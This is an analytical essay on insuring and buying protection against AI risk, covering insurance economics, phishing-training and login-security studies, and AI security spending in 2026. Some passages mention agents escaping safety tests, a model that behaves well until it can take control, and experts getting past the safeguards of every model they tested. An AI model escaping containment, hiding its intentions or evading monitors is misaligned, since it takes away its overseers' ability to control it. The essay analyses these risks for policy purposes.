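Trout finds the most room for improvement in large, rare accidents that harm outsiders, and the least in small accidents that harm a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it sometimes made firms more careless or helped only slightly.

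Insurers don't always make the effort to reduce risk, even where they could. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals do best, because their owners benefit directly from fewer accidents. Competition can reduce an insurer's interest in safety research, since a rival can win over the customers whom the research has made safer. Trout also favours strict liability, because if a firm has to pay only when it was negligent, its insurer may find it cheaper to win in court than to prevent the accident.

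Insurers struggle with harms that appear late. Asbestos exposures in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, led to lawsuits decades later. Insurers also struggle with crime, because a criminal may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom. Insurance is therefore better suited to accidental loss of control than to misuse.

On this analysis, frontier AI needs the help of insurers because labs are racing for customers, rivals benefit from each other's safety research, and start-up founders tend to be overconfident. Trout concludes that insurance could reduce catastrophic risk considerably, but only if governments intervene.

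### Nuclear power, cyberattacks and terrorism

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance, placed liability for accidents on them, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with contributions from the industry, so every operator must now help pay if one plant has a very serious accident.

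Insurers responded to the Act by forming a joint association, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. According to Trout, these ratings agree fairly well with the government regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index. This is good evidence that a specialist insurer can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that the higher premiums improved safety, since the regulator was also inspecting the plants and could close them.

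Trout also cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years, and later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. But the insurers may have had newer information, since the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, after the government report. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so an insurer's caution can be mistaken for accurate forecasting.

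AI developers would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants, because a reactor runs for decades while a lab may replace its best model within months. Even in nuclear power, private insurers cover only the first part of the losses from a disaster, and their maximum cover has hardly grown in real terms since 1957.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because attackers adapt and thousands of customers use the same software. It has been profitable. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as a sign of good pricing. But Merck, one of NotPetya's largest victims, claimed $1.4 billion under property policies, so the cyber figures leave out some of the damage. Cyber insurers also exclude or cap many catastrophic losses. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and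 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic.

Profit doesn't show that insurers improved their customers' security. Trout discusses two critics, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers struggle to price an individual company's risk and rely heavily on crude facts such as its size and sector. They also found that insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information after an attack, which may reduce what the company owes but prevents anyone else from learning from the attack. Trout replies that insurers can still require precautions, and that even a crude premium discourages reckless growth because it rises with the size of the business. Schwarcz and Wolff's findings are still a serious problem for any plan that depends on learning from claims.

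Insurers have failed to price dangers they overlooked. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. When the pandemic came, life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped fairly well, but insurers that covered interruptions to business hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger even with poor data, but only if they have thought of it. He adds that governments missed the same dangers.

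### What insurers now sell and exclude

The best-known specialist is the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout. Fortune (2025) reported its public launch with $15 million from investors, and Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reported a further $40 million in September 2026. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. BSI, a separate certification company, audits the customer's policies and procedures, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. This partly answers the complaint that AIUC checks everything itself.

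The society part of AIUC-1 calls for guardrails against catastrophic misuse, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The insurance is aimed at more ordinary failures. In The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive gives the example of a retailer whose chatbot misinforms customers about returning goods. A company could meet the standard's requirements on weapons without being insured for a pandemic.

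Other insurers also sell cover for commercial losses. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as offering cover for problems such as false output, poor performance and intellectual property infringement. Armilla AI advertises up to $25 million of cover, backed by the Lloyd's of London market. California's frontier AI law counts property damage as catastrophic when it exceeds $1 billion, 40 times Armilla AI's maximum.

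Many companies have had some insurance for AI without knowing it, because their ordinary policies neither mentioned nor excluded it. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Nobody had priced it, and insurers have begun to remove it. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion in 2026 for liability "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The insurer Berkley wrote an exclusion that it labelled "absolute". S&P Global relayed a report that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that even policies with no obvious AI exclusion can reduce cover through narrower definitions, and the consultancy EPC Group reports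 that Beazley and QBE have introduced limits on AI losses of around 10% of the policy's total.

In August 2026, after the escapes from safety tests, cyber insurers were still working out whether an agent acting by itself counts as an attacker under their policies. Some have since offered explicit cover. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reported one example in September. In November, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) described a policy for small businesses whose standard insurance no longer covers their agents, as Verisk's exclusions spread. Insurers were thus removing AI from ordinary policies and selling some of the cover back separately.

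An exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company must again bear its own losses. But if it can't pay for the harm it does to others, the victims bear the loss. The new exclusions change little for catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly already exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for any single event.

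### Why catastrophes are difficult to insure

Test results can partly replace missing claims data when failures are common, because the insurer soon finds out whether its forecasts were right. If it predicts ten deleted databases and pays for thirty, it can raise its prices. But an insurer covering engineered pandemics could collect premiums for years without learning whether it had charged enough.

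Shared models create a separate problem because they can cause many customers to have losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Premiums that only covered the expected loss would take a century to reach that amount.

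The danger is realistic because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those providers for now. This is prudent for the insurers, but it leaves uninsured one of the main ways an AI failure could become a catastrophe.

Private insurers also don't have enough money to cover an AI catastrophe. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. The spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers is around $1.1 trillion, and it also has to support their policies for fires, storms and car accidents. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of it.

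Finally, a policy is worthless after human extinction, and perhaps also after a permanent loss of control in which courts and banks no longer work. Trout and colleagues accept this but argue that insuring against smaller disasters may still help, because the same failures could cause larger ones. This is plausible for poor containment, since an insurer that had paid claims for damage by several escaped agents would demand better barriers, which might later hold a more dangerous agent. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it can take control, because such a model would cause no smaller accidents for an insurer to learn from.

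### Whether developers should have to buy insurance

Trout thinks that a badly designed insurance law would achieve little. If it made many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price, learn about the risk only as claims came in, and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would have a stake in their safety.

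He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, each with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Cover from captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, wouldn't qualify. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6–10% of the maximum payment for a few hundred million dollars of cover and mostly refuse to provide more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers create a joint association, like the one for nuclear power, if the developers didn't.

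Even with such a law, premiums might give developers only a weak reason to become safer. At a 6% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year. If the true annual chance of a full payout were 0.1%, expected claims would be only $2 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would then save the insurer $1 million, less than 1% of the premium. The developer would get a large discount only if the safeguard also convinced the insurer that it had overestimated the risk. Developers could earn that discount with good evidence of safety, but they might also earn it with a certificate that persuades insurers without showing that the risk is low.

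Having $2 billion of insurance also wouldn't put much more money at stake for the largest companies. Trout calculates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion bill. He expects the benefit to come mainly from having an institution whose only job is to study and prevent these disasters. A mutual could also fund research that no single lab wants to pay for, and labs could lend it their engineers.

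This is a reasonable hope, but the developers would own the organisation that inspects them. Nuclear operators had good reason to report a careless peer, since an accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and most of them weren't competing for the same customers. AI labs would have the same reason to report each other, but they are direct rivals and might withhold the information the mutual most needed.

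Trout considers two political objections. The first is that insurers might lobby to reduce their customers' liability, though a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. The second is that private inspection might keep the government from developing its own expertise. He takes the second objection more seriously, but notes that insurers sometimes help bring about regulation, as when car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout's employer would probably gain from wider use of insurance, although it didn't fund the article and the mutual he prefers would be a non-profit.

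### Paying for what private insurers can't cover

Governments could promise to pay for losses above the limit of private coverage, as the United States did for nuclear accidents and later for terrorism. Trout and colleagues argue that such a promise, often called a backstop, would give insurers the confidence to cover more of the risk themselves. After September 2001, the lack of terrorism insurance halted major construction projects until governments intervened.

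A free backstop would make developers less careful, because taxpayers would bear the largest losses. A flat fee would do little to fix this. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout suggests that governments could charge developers according to their risk. If a developer had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fair premium for the damage above $20 billion would be $980 million a year, and halving the chance would save the developer $490 million a year. The premium would work as a tax on risk, so it could change the developer's behaviour even if the disaster would leave nobody alive to collect a payout.

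However, officials would have to estimate the chance, and developers would lobby hard for a low figure, because the premium would be $98 million at 0.01% and $9.8 billion at 1%. Trout mentions prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as a possible source of estimates, but says they need much more work. They seem least suited to the worst disasters, because nobody could collect their winnings if civilisation ended.

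Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who receive interest but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster occurs. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that these bonds can pay quickly, which helps recovery. They also warn that the event that triggers payment may not match the actual losses, citing the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disrupted computers worldwide in 2024. Agreeing on a trigger for loss of control over AI would be even harder.

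Courts could make developers pay for uninsurable risk before a disaster happens. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for extra damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. Suppose a developer's practices create a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 5% yearly chance of a small accident with the same cause. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million a year, so a court would have to add $2 billion to the damages for each small accident to make the developer pay that much on average. An insurer that covered such awards would have a strong reason to look for minor failures that resemble major ones.

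A court would have to estimate those probabilities from very little evidence, and each side would hire experts to dispute the other's figures. The rarer the warnings, the larger the award has to be. If the small accident had only a 0.1% yearly chance, the extra damages would be $100 billion, which few developers could pay. A developer would pay nothing in advance for a disaster that gave no warning. Large awards would also encourage developers to hide near misses. Some near misses leave nobody with a loss to sue over. Rooprai and Saini note, for example, that the agents that escaped from tests in 2026 caused no reported damage. A regulator could impose a charge in such cases, but only if developers had to disclose the escapes and someone independent could judge how close each escape had come to causing a disaster.

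## Experiments on fear, attention and whether security products work

Unless a court or regulator makes developers pay for near misses, how much protection companies buy depends largely on what worries them. The best evidence about worry and buying comes from insurance, where researchers can ask people what they would pay or look at what they bought. This evidence is about individuals and households, so it applies to companies buying AI security only by analogy.

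### What frightened people will pay for

In 1993 Eric Johnson, who studies consumer decisions, and three colleagues asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. *Rediscovering Risk* (Johnson, 2004) reports average answers of $14.12 for a policy that covered only terrorism and $12.13 for one that covered death from any cause. The second policy pays out whenever the first does, so it can't be worth less. Johnson's explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and terrorism comes to mind more easily than "any cause".

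The gap is only $1.99, and Johnson's summary doesn't give the number of participants. But a similar question about hospital insurance produced a much larger gap. People said they would pay $89.10 for a policy that covered disease, $69.55 for one that covered accidents, and $41.53 for one that covered a hospital stay for any reason. All of these purchases were hypothetical.

Presentation can affect real purchases too. Car insurers can offer drivers a discount for giving up the right to sue for pain and suffering, or charge them extra for keeping it. The two offers can be worth the same, but drivers dislike the surcharge more. New Jersey and Pennsylvania presented the choice differently, and Johnson puts the resulting difference in sales at a billion dollars. This was a quasi-experiment, because nobody assigned drivers to the two states at random.

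If buyers of AI security behave similarly, a product advertised as protection against rogue agents could outsell a broader one that restricts both rogue agents and careless employees. Frightened buyers may also give little weight to how likely the danger is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment in which some people faced a 1% chance of an electric shock and others a 99% chance. The median person would pay $7 to avoid the 1% chance and $10 to avoid the 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, the amount was 18 times as high at 99% as at 1%.

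Taken literally, the answers about the shock imply that reducing the chance from 99% to 1% is worth only $3, while removing the last percentage point is worth $7. The subtraction is rough because it compares different people, but it suggests that an honest vendor that reports catching 92.9% of serious failures may lose frightened customers to one that promises complete safety.

Corporate buyers are usually professionals, but expertise may not protect them. *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001* (Hogarth, 2002) describes a study of experienced forensic psychologists who had to decide whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients had reoffended, 41% refused, but only 21% refused when they read that the chance was 20%.

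### Why demand falls between disasters

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) studies flood insurance through a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control determined who experienced the danger. It uses nationwide American records of large regional floods and insurance policies. Purchases rose sharply in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to their earlier level. They also rose, at one third of the rate, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with those that had. News coverage is the obvious explanation, although people in the same region may also know some of the victims.

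The risk of flooding doesn't fade in the same way. Gallagher (2014) found that the pattern best fitted people who learn from floods but forget older ones or know little about them. Gallagher also notes that homeowners make little use of information from many years ago, even when official maps summarise it. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), an observational study of 153 counties in Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also found that the effect of a recent flood faded quickly. Price had relatively little effect on how many households bought insurance, so discounts might do little to keep them insured.

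Suppose a fifth of companies monitor their AI agents, and an alarming incident raises the share to three fifths. If half of the added companies still monitoring stop each year, only a quarter of all companies will have a monitor three years later. If a much more serious failure begins then, companies will be little better prepared for it than they were before the incident.

A danger that has never occurred may not raise demand even temporarily. Hogarth argues that fear, whether inherited or learned, responds to dangers that someone has already experienced. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who found that societies usually make new technologies safer by learning from accidents. For example, Concorde flew for about 25 years before its first fatal crash, and nobody saw a need to change its undercarriage until then. A catastrophe might leave nobody able to make such changes.

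Smaller warnings don't always help. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, suggest that buyers and insurers ignore dangers whose probability seems to be below some threshold. In 1993 a bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage, yet American insurers didn't consider terrorism a credible threat at home. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) reports that before the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, chemical firms thought such an accident too unlikely to consider. Demand for protection may therefore be lowest before the first catastrophe, when protection could do the most good.

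When people do become afraid, sellers can profit without offering more protection against the thing people fear. Hogarth notes that two months after the attacks of September 2001, the insurer Allianz's share price had risen 31% and Axa's 44%. He attributes this to investors expecting more demand and higher prices for insurance in general. But by February 2002, an American official was telling Congress that insurers had decided terrorism was not an insurable risk. Fear can also make people avoid an activity instead of paying to make it safer. Major American airlines reported 25–33% fewer passengers in October 2001. These observations come from a single crisis, and other things also affected share prices and travel.

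Unlike floods, small AI incidents are now frequent enough to keep reminding buyers of the danger. But buyers will want protection against the incidents they have read about, and that protection may not work against a model that hides its intentions.

A brief period of fear is most useful when it leads to permanent protection. Households have to renew flood insurance every year, but the limits on building occupancy that authorities introduced after deadly fires remain in force even after people forget the fires. In AI security, a repair to widely used software keeps protecting people after the buyer loses interest, while a monitor protects them only until the subscription ends.

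### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested the complaint about distraction. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

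Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. But they measured opinions after a few headlines, so their experiments can't rule out an effect from years of news coverage.

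The experiments are also less informative about budgets, because a person can worry more about two dangers at once, but a security department that spends money on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the results count against distraction in individuals but don't show how institutions divide their attention, money and expertise. The review contrasts these results with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

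In the third experiment, participants also rated AI as less able to cause existential harm than immediate harm, and thought existential harm less likely in the next ten years. Across the experiments, participants' most pressing concerns were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, even after they had read about threats to humanity. But they gave existential and immediate harms about the same score for the impact each would have if it occurred. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too coarse to distinguish a serious harm from the end of civilisation, or perhaps participants didn't picture the catastrophe very clearly.

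These answers predate the AI incidents of 2026 and may have changed since. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though they tested messages on 1,063 people instead of asking for a ranking. They wanted to find out how to mobilise the public, and concluded that concern rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Companies and legislators who respond to public concern will therefore have more reason to pay for protection against near-term harm than against loss of control.

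### Phishing training and the second login step

A security product may not work, whatever persuades a company to buy it. Phishing training is a good test because employers buy it widely, it is a multi-billion-dollar industry, and researchers can count how often people click on phishing links. It is also one of the existing defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, whom it had randomly assigned to five groups of roughly equal size. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just received.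 In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. This difference was statistically significant, but which email people received mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. For the holiday message, the click rate was 31.0% in the untrained group and averaged about 30.8% in the trained groups. If a criminal sent that message to ten employees who decided independently, the chance of at least one click would be about 97% with or without training.

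The effect was small partly because people ignored the training. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. In the groups given interactive training, employees who had completed a session were about 19% less likely to fail later than those who had not. But this comparison was not randomised, and conscientious employees may have been more likely to finish. Employees who completed several plain-text sessions did worse, perhaps because only people who kept failing were offered several.

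The medical centre also required all employees to take annual security training from another vendor. Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. This evidence is only correlational, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

The trial has other limits. It covered one organisation, counted clicks instead of stolen passwords, and didn't measure whether training made people report suspicious messages sooner. The error page may also have taught the control group something. But the finding is supported by an earlier study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit from this kind of training and some evidence of harm.

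Employers may keep buying the training even if it does little, because it can satisfy regulations or insurers' guidelines. They also can't easily tell how well it works, like buyers in Akerlof's used-car market.

A second login step, such as a code from a phone app, seems to be much more effective. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) is an observational study of business accounts at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. From the results, the researchers estimated that intruders had entered 1.0071% of all accounts without the second step and 0.0079% of those with it, a rate 99.22% lower.

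Companies that require a second step may be more careful in other ways, and Microsoft sells the product its staff were assessing. But the difference is so large that these objections probably can't explain most of it. Even if the protected accounts would have been ten times safer anyway, the second step would still have reduced their risk by about 92%. Meyer and colleagues also examined 7,861 protected accounts where attackers tried to use a leaked password. The second step stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Strong passwords can't explain that result, because the attackers already had the passwords.

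The second step is cheap and requires little more from users than a device and a few seconds. Training works only if an employee recognises the trick, whereas the second step can limit the damage after the trick has succeeded. This is a reason to favour AI security products that restrict what an agent can reach over those that depend on somebody noticing its bad behaviour, although the restrictions may not hold against a capable agent.

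Even good login protection is less reliable against more determined attackers. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing attacks but only 76% of attacks aimed at particular people.

### How well AI safeguards resist experts

Safeguards against misuse of AI seem to have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute employs experts to attack the protections on leading models, including those meant to prevent help with biological weapons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that the experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the newer one's safeguards, hours rather than minutes. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

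These were expert tests, not randomised experiments, and a comparison of two models can't show how typical the improvement was. The institute found that protection varied between models and between kinds of dangerous request. The results are also a year old, and developers have since released more capable models.

A fortyfold increase is still valuable. It probably stops many people who are only curious, and it gives a company more time to notice repeated attempts and close an account. It offers less protection against a well-funded group that can spend days on the problem, or against a novice who gets a working method from an expert. This result concerns only misuse. The institute's work on monitoring, discussed earlier, gives less reason for optimism about loss of control.

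### Why a trial can't measure catastrophic risk

The phishing trial could detect a small effect because clicks were common, with about 10% of recipients clicking in a typical mailing. A trial of a product meant to prevent catastrophe would need far more data. Suppose that each AI lab has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and that a monitor halves that chance. Researchers would need about 47,000 years of lab operation with the monitor and another 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. With 12 labs, the trial would take nearly 8,000 years and include about 70 catastrophes.

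None of these studies can show that a product reduces the chance of catastrophe. The insurance studies measure what people buy or say they would buy, and Hoes and Gilardi measure opinions. The security studies measure clicks, break-ins and the time experts need, which are at best early steps in a chain of events that could lead to catastrophe.

Researchers have to use such substitutes, but phishing training shows how they can mislead. In earlier laboratory studies, trained volunteers did better on security quizzes and at recognising phishing emails. Ho and colleagues suggest that this was partly because volunteers paid more attention, since those in one such study spent 15 minutes on training that employees at work usually closed within seconds. A monitor that scores well on failures planted by its vendor could similarly disappoint in a busy lab, where staff may dismiss its alarms.

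Average results can also mislead. UC San Diego Health sent a mix of weak and persuasive emails, but a criminal who had seen the results would send only the most successful one, which was about holidays. Similarly, an AI safeguard that stops most attacks in a test may do little against someone who knows which attacks it misses. For catastrophic misuse, its performance against the most successful attack matters more than its average performance.

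## What buyers spent after the 2026 alarms, and whether sellers exaggerate

Most experiments on fear and buying concern individuals, but in 2026 a run of alarming news about AI gave companies reasons to be afraid too. Security vendors' financial accounts show part of how those companies responded. Interest in the vendors' products, their share prices and their revenue moved at different speeds and sometimes in opposite directions, so a change in one is poor evidence of a change in another.

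### Share prices, interest and revenue

The year's first alarm came on 20 February, when Anthropic released a limited preview of a code scanner, Claude Code Security, and investors worried that AI would replace security companies. According to SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026), CrowdStrike, which detects intruders on its customers' computers, lost more than 17% of its value over two trading days, and Zscaler and Okta lost roughly 15% each. Analysts at UBS thought investors were judging the industry too broadly. They expected AI to hurt code-scanning businesses, but not those that control logins or monitor millions of computers in real time.

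In the spring, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company offered it only to vetted partners and customers. This time the news helped the security industry. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said on its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 1 September, that he had tried for eight years to interest other chief executives in cybersecurity and failed, but "Dario did a phenomenal job by having Mythos", referring to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Chief executives now wanted to know what the model meant for them, how to get access to it, and how to test their own systems. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, mentioned Mythos 11 times on his company's call, according to Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*.

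Arora was talking to investors and had an incentive to sound optimistic. His remark is believable, but it only describes meetings. On the same call, he said that customers take time to run trials and choose a supplier, and that security sales would grow more slowly than sales of AI coding agents. The finance chief of SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, also warned that budgets take several quarters or years to change.

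Share prices recovered sooner. By June, Palo Alto Networks shares had risen 45% since its results of the previous November, compared with 16% for the S&P 500, according to 24/7 Wall St. By late November, CrowdStrike was worth about $235 billion, and it agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, paid entirely in its own shares. CrowdStrike could therefore fund an expansion partly on investors' expectations, before the money from customers had arrived.

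Revenue is the hardest of the three to read, mainly because Palo Alto Networks bought two large companies during the year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Palo Alto Networks' revenue | Growth on a year earlier | CrowdStrike's revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April | $3.0 billion | 31% | $1.39 billion | 26% |
| May–July | $3.41 billion | 34% | $1.47 billion | 26% |
| August–October | $3.44 billion | 39% | $1.58 billion | 28% |

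Palo Alto Networks (2026) had grown by 15% in the quarter before these, and acquisitions seem to explain most of the apparent doubling in its growth when Mythos appeared. The company disclosed that $388 million of its February–April revenue came from the newly acquired CyberArk and Chronosphere. Without that money, revenue grew by about 14%, slightly less than before. For May–July, the annual figures the company gave for the acquired businesses suggest growth of about 16% without them, which is at most a small acceleration. Despite higher sales, Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported a net loss of $282 million for May–July, largely because of a $524 million accounting charge on its convertible notes.

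CrowdStrike's figures are better evidence of new demand. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day. New contracts raise it immediately, whereas revenue arrives over the life of the contract. CrowdStrike added $333 million of recurring revenue in May–July 2026, 51% more than in the same months of 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2026). In August–October it added $419 million, 58% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Over the summer, the company expected the amount added in the full financial year to grow by about 28%. It raised this forecast to 34% in August and 45% in November.

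Something surprised CrowdStrike, but Mythos can't explain all of the company's growth. Its recurring revenue had grown faster each quarter for five quarters, so the acceleration began in 2025. 24/7 Wall St. credits a flexible licence that encourages customers to buy more CrowdStrike products.

Companies also had more AI to protect. *CrowdStrike, Okta Warn AI Is Turning Cybersecurity Into an Enterprise Imperative* (Willing, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's statement that use of Claude on its customers' computers had risen by more than 400% in recent months. Companies that use more AI would buy more security for it even if they were no more worried than before. None of the published figures separates the effect of fear from the effect of growing AI use. The two are hard to separate even in principle because, as customers told Kurtz, security worries were holding back their use of AI.

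### What the money bought

Very little of this revenue comes from products made for AI. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, which covers chatbots and agents, passed $100 million in recurring revenue within a year of going on general sale, faster than any of the company's earlier products. That is about 1% of the $9.1 billion in recurring revenue from what Palo Alto Networks calls next-generation security. CrowdStrike's equivalent, Falcon Guardian, passed $100 million shortly after October, when the company's total was $6.26 billion according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), so its share is about 1.6%. Okta, which manages logins, told investors that AI security probably wouldn't materially affect its results before its 2028 financial year.

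The rest is mostly conventional security. Palo Alto Networks described three of its largest deals from May–July. A telecoms company paid $126 million for firewalls and secure remote access, and an IT services company spent $72 million on network security, threat detection and login control. The third deal, with a payments company, was worth $53 million and was the only one for which Arora mentioned Prisma AIRS. That product's price was in the "high seven figures", less than a fifth of the total. Customers who start by asking about rogue agents often end up replacing old equipment. Okta's chief executive said his own customers similarly start by asking how to secure AI and go on to modernise their login systems.

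Still, a conventional product can matter more for serious risk than one with AI in its name. An attack that disabled power or water across a country could kill many people, and the equipment that runs these services is old and hard to patch. Arora gave the example of an oil rig at sea, where somebody may have to visit to install a patch. By its own figures, Palo Alto Networks can write a rule that blocks attacks on a newly found flaw and send it to customers' firewalls in under four hours, while patching takes 55 days. The rule stops only attacks that pass through the firewall. If it works as described, it reduces the risk from one route to catastrophic misuse, at least for utilities that pay for it.

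A few buyers are AI labs. Arora listed labs, governments and specialist cloud companies among the new customers for firewalls to protect large computing centres. Several of these customers placed orders worth millions of dollars, which are small sums for Arora's company, with its annual revenue of $11.5 billion. Better security at a lab makes it harder for criminals or a hostile state to steal a dangerous model, a serious risk that few other purchases address.

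Buyers spend the least on preventing catastrophic loss of control. Falcon Guardian includes what CrowdStrike (2026) calls an "AI Kill Switch", which stops unauthorised activity by agents while they run. This understandably appeals to a company like the Okta customer that found 50 Claude agents on its systems and, a few weeks later, 1,500. But the switch protects the customer only from agents it runs itself, and the most capable models are at the labs. Investors are also backing companies that specialise in monitoring agents, such as Raindrop, which raised $35 million in September (Metinko, 2026). That funding shows that investors expect customers to buy monitoring, but not that the monitoring would stop a model trying to evade it.

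### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos so that defenders could look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything as good. Selected organisations could use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model searches the code and reports possible flaws, and a person checks whether each one is real. Someone then tells the software's maintainers, usually in private. The maintainers write a patch, which every user then has to install. Mythos made the search much faster, but people still had to do the other steps.

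By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed in open-source software. Volunteers maintain many of these projects in their spare time. Some users won't yet have installed the patches that exist. The count excludes whatever Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products.

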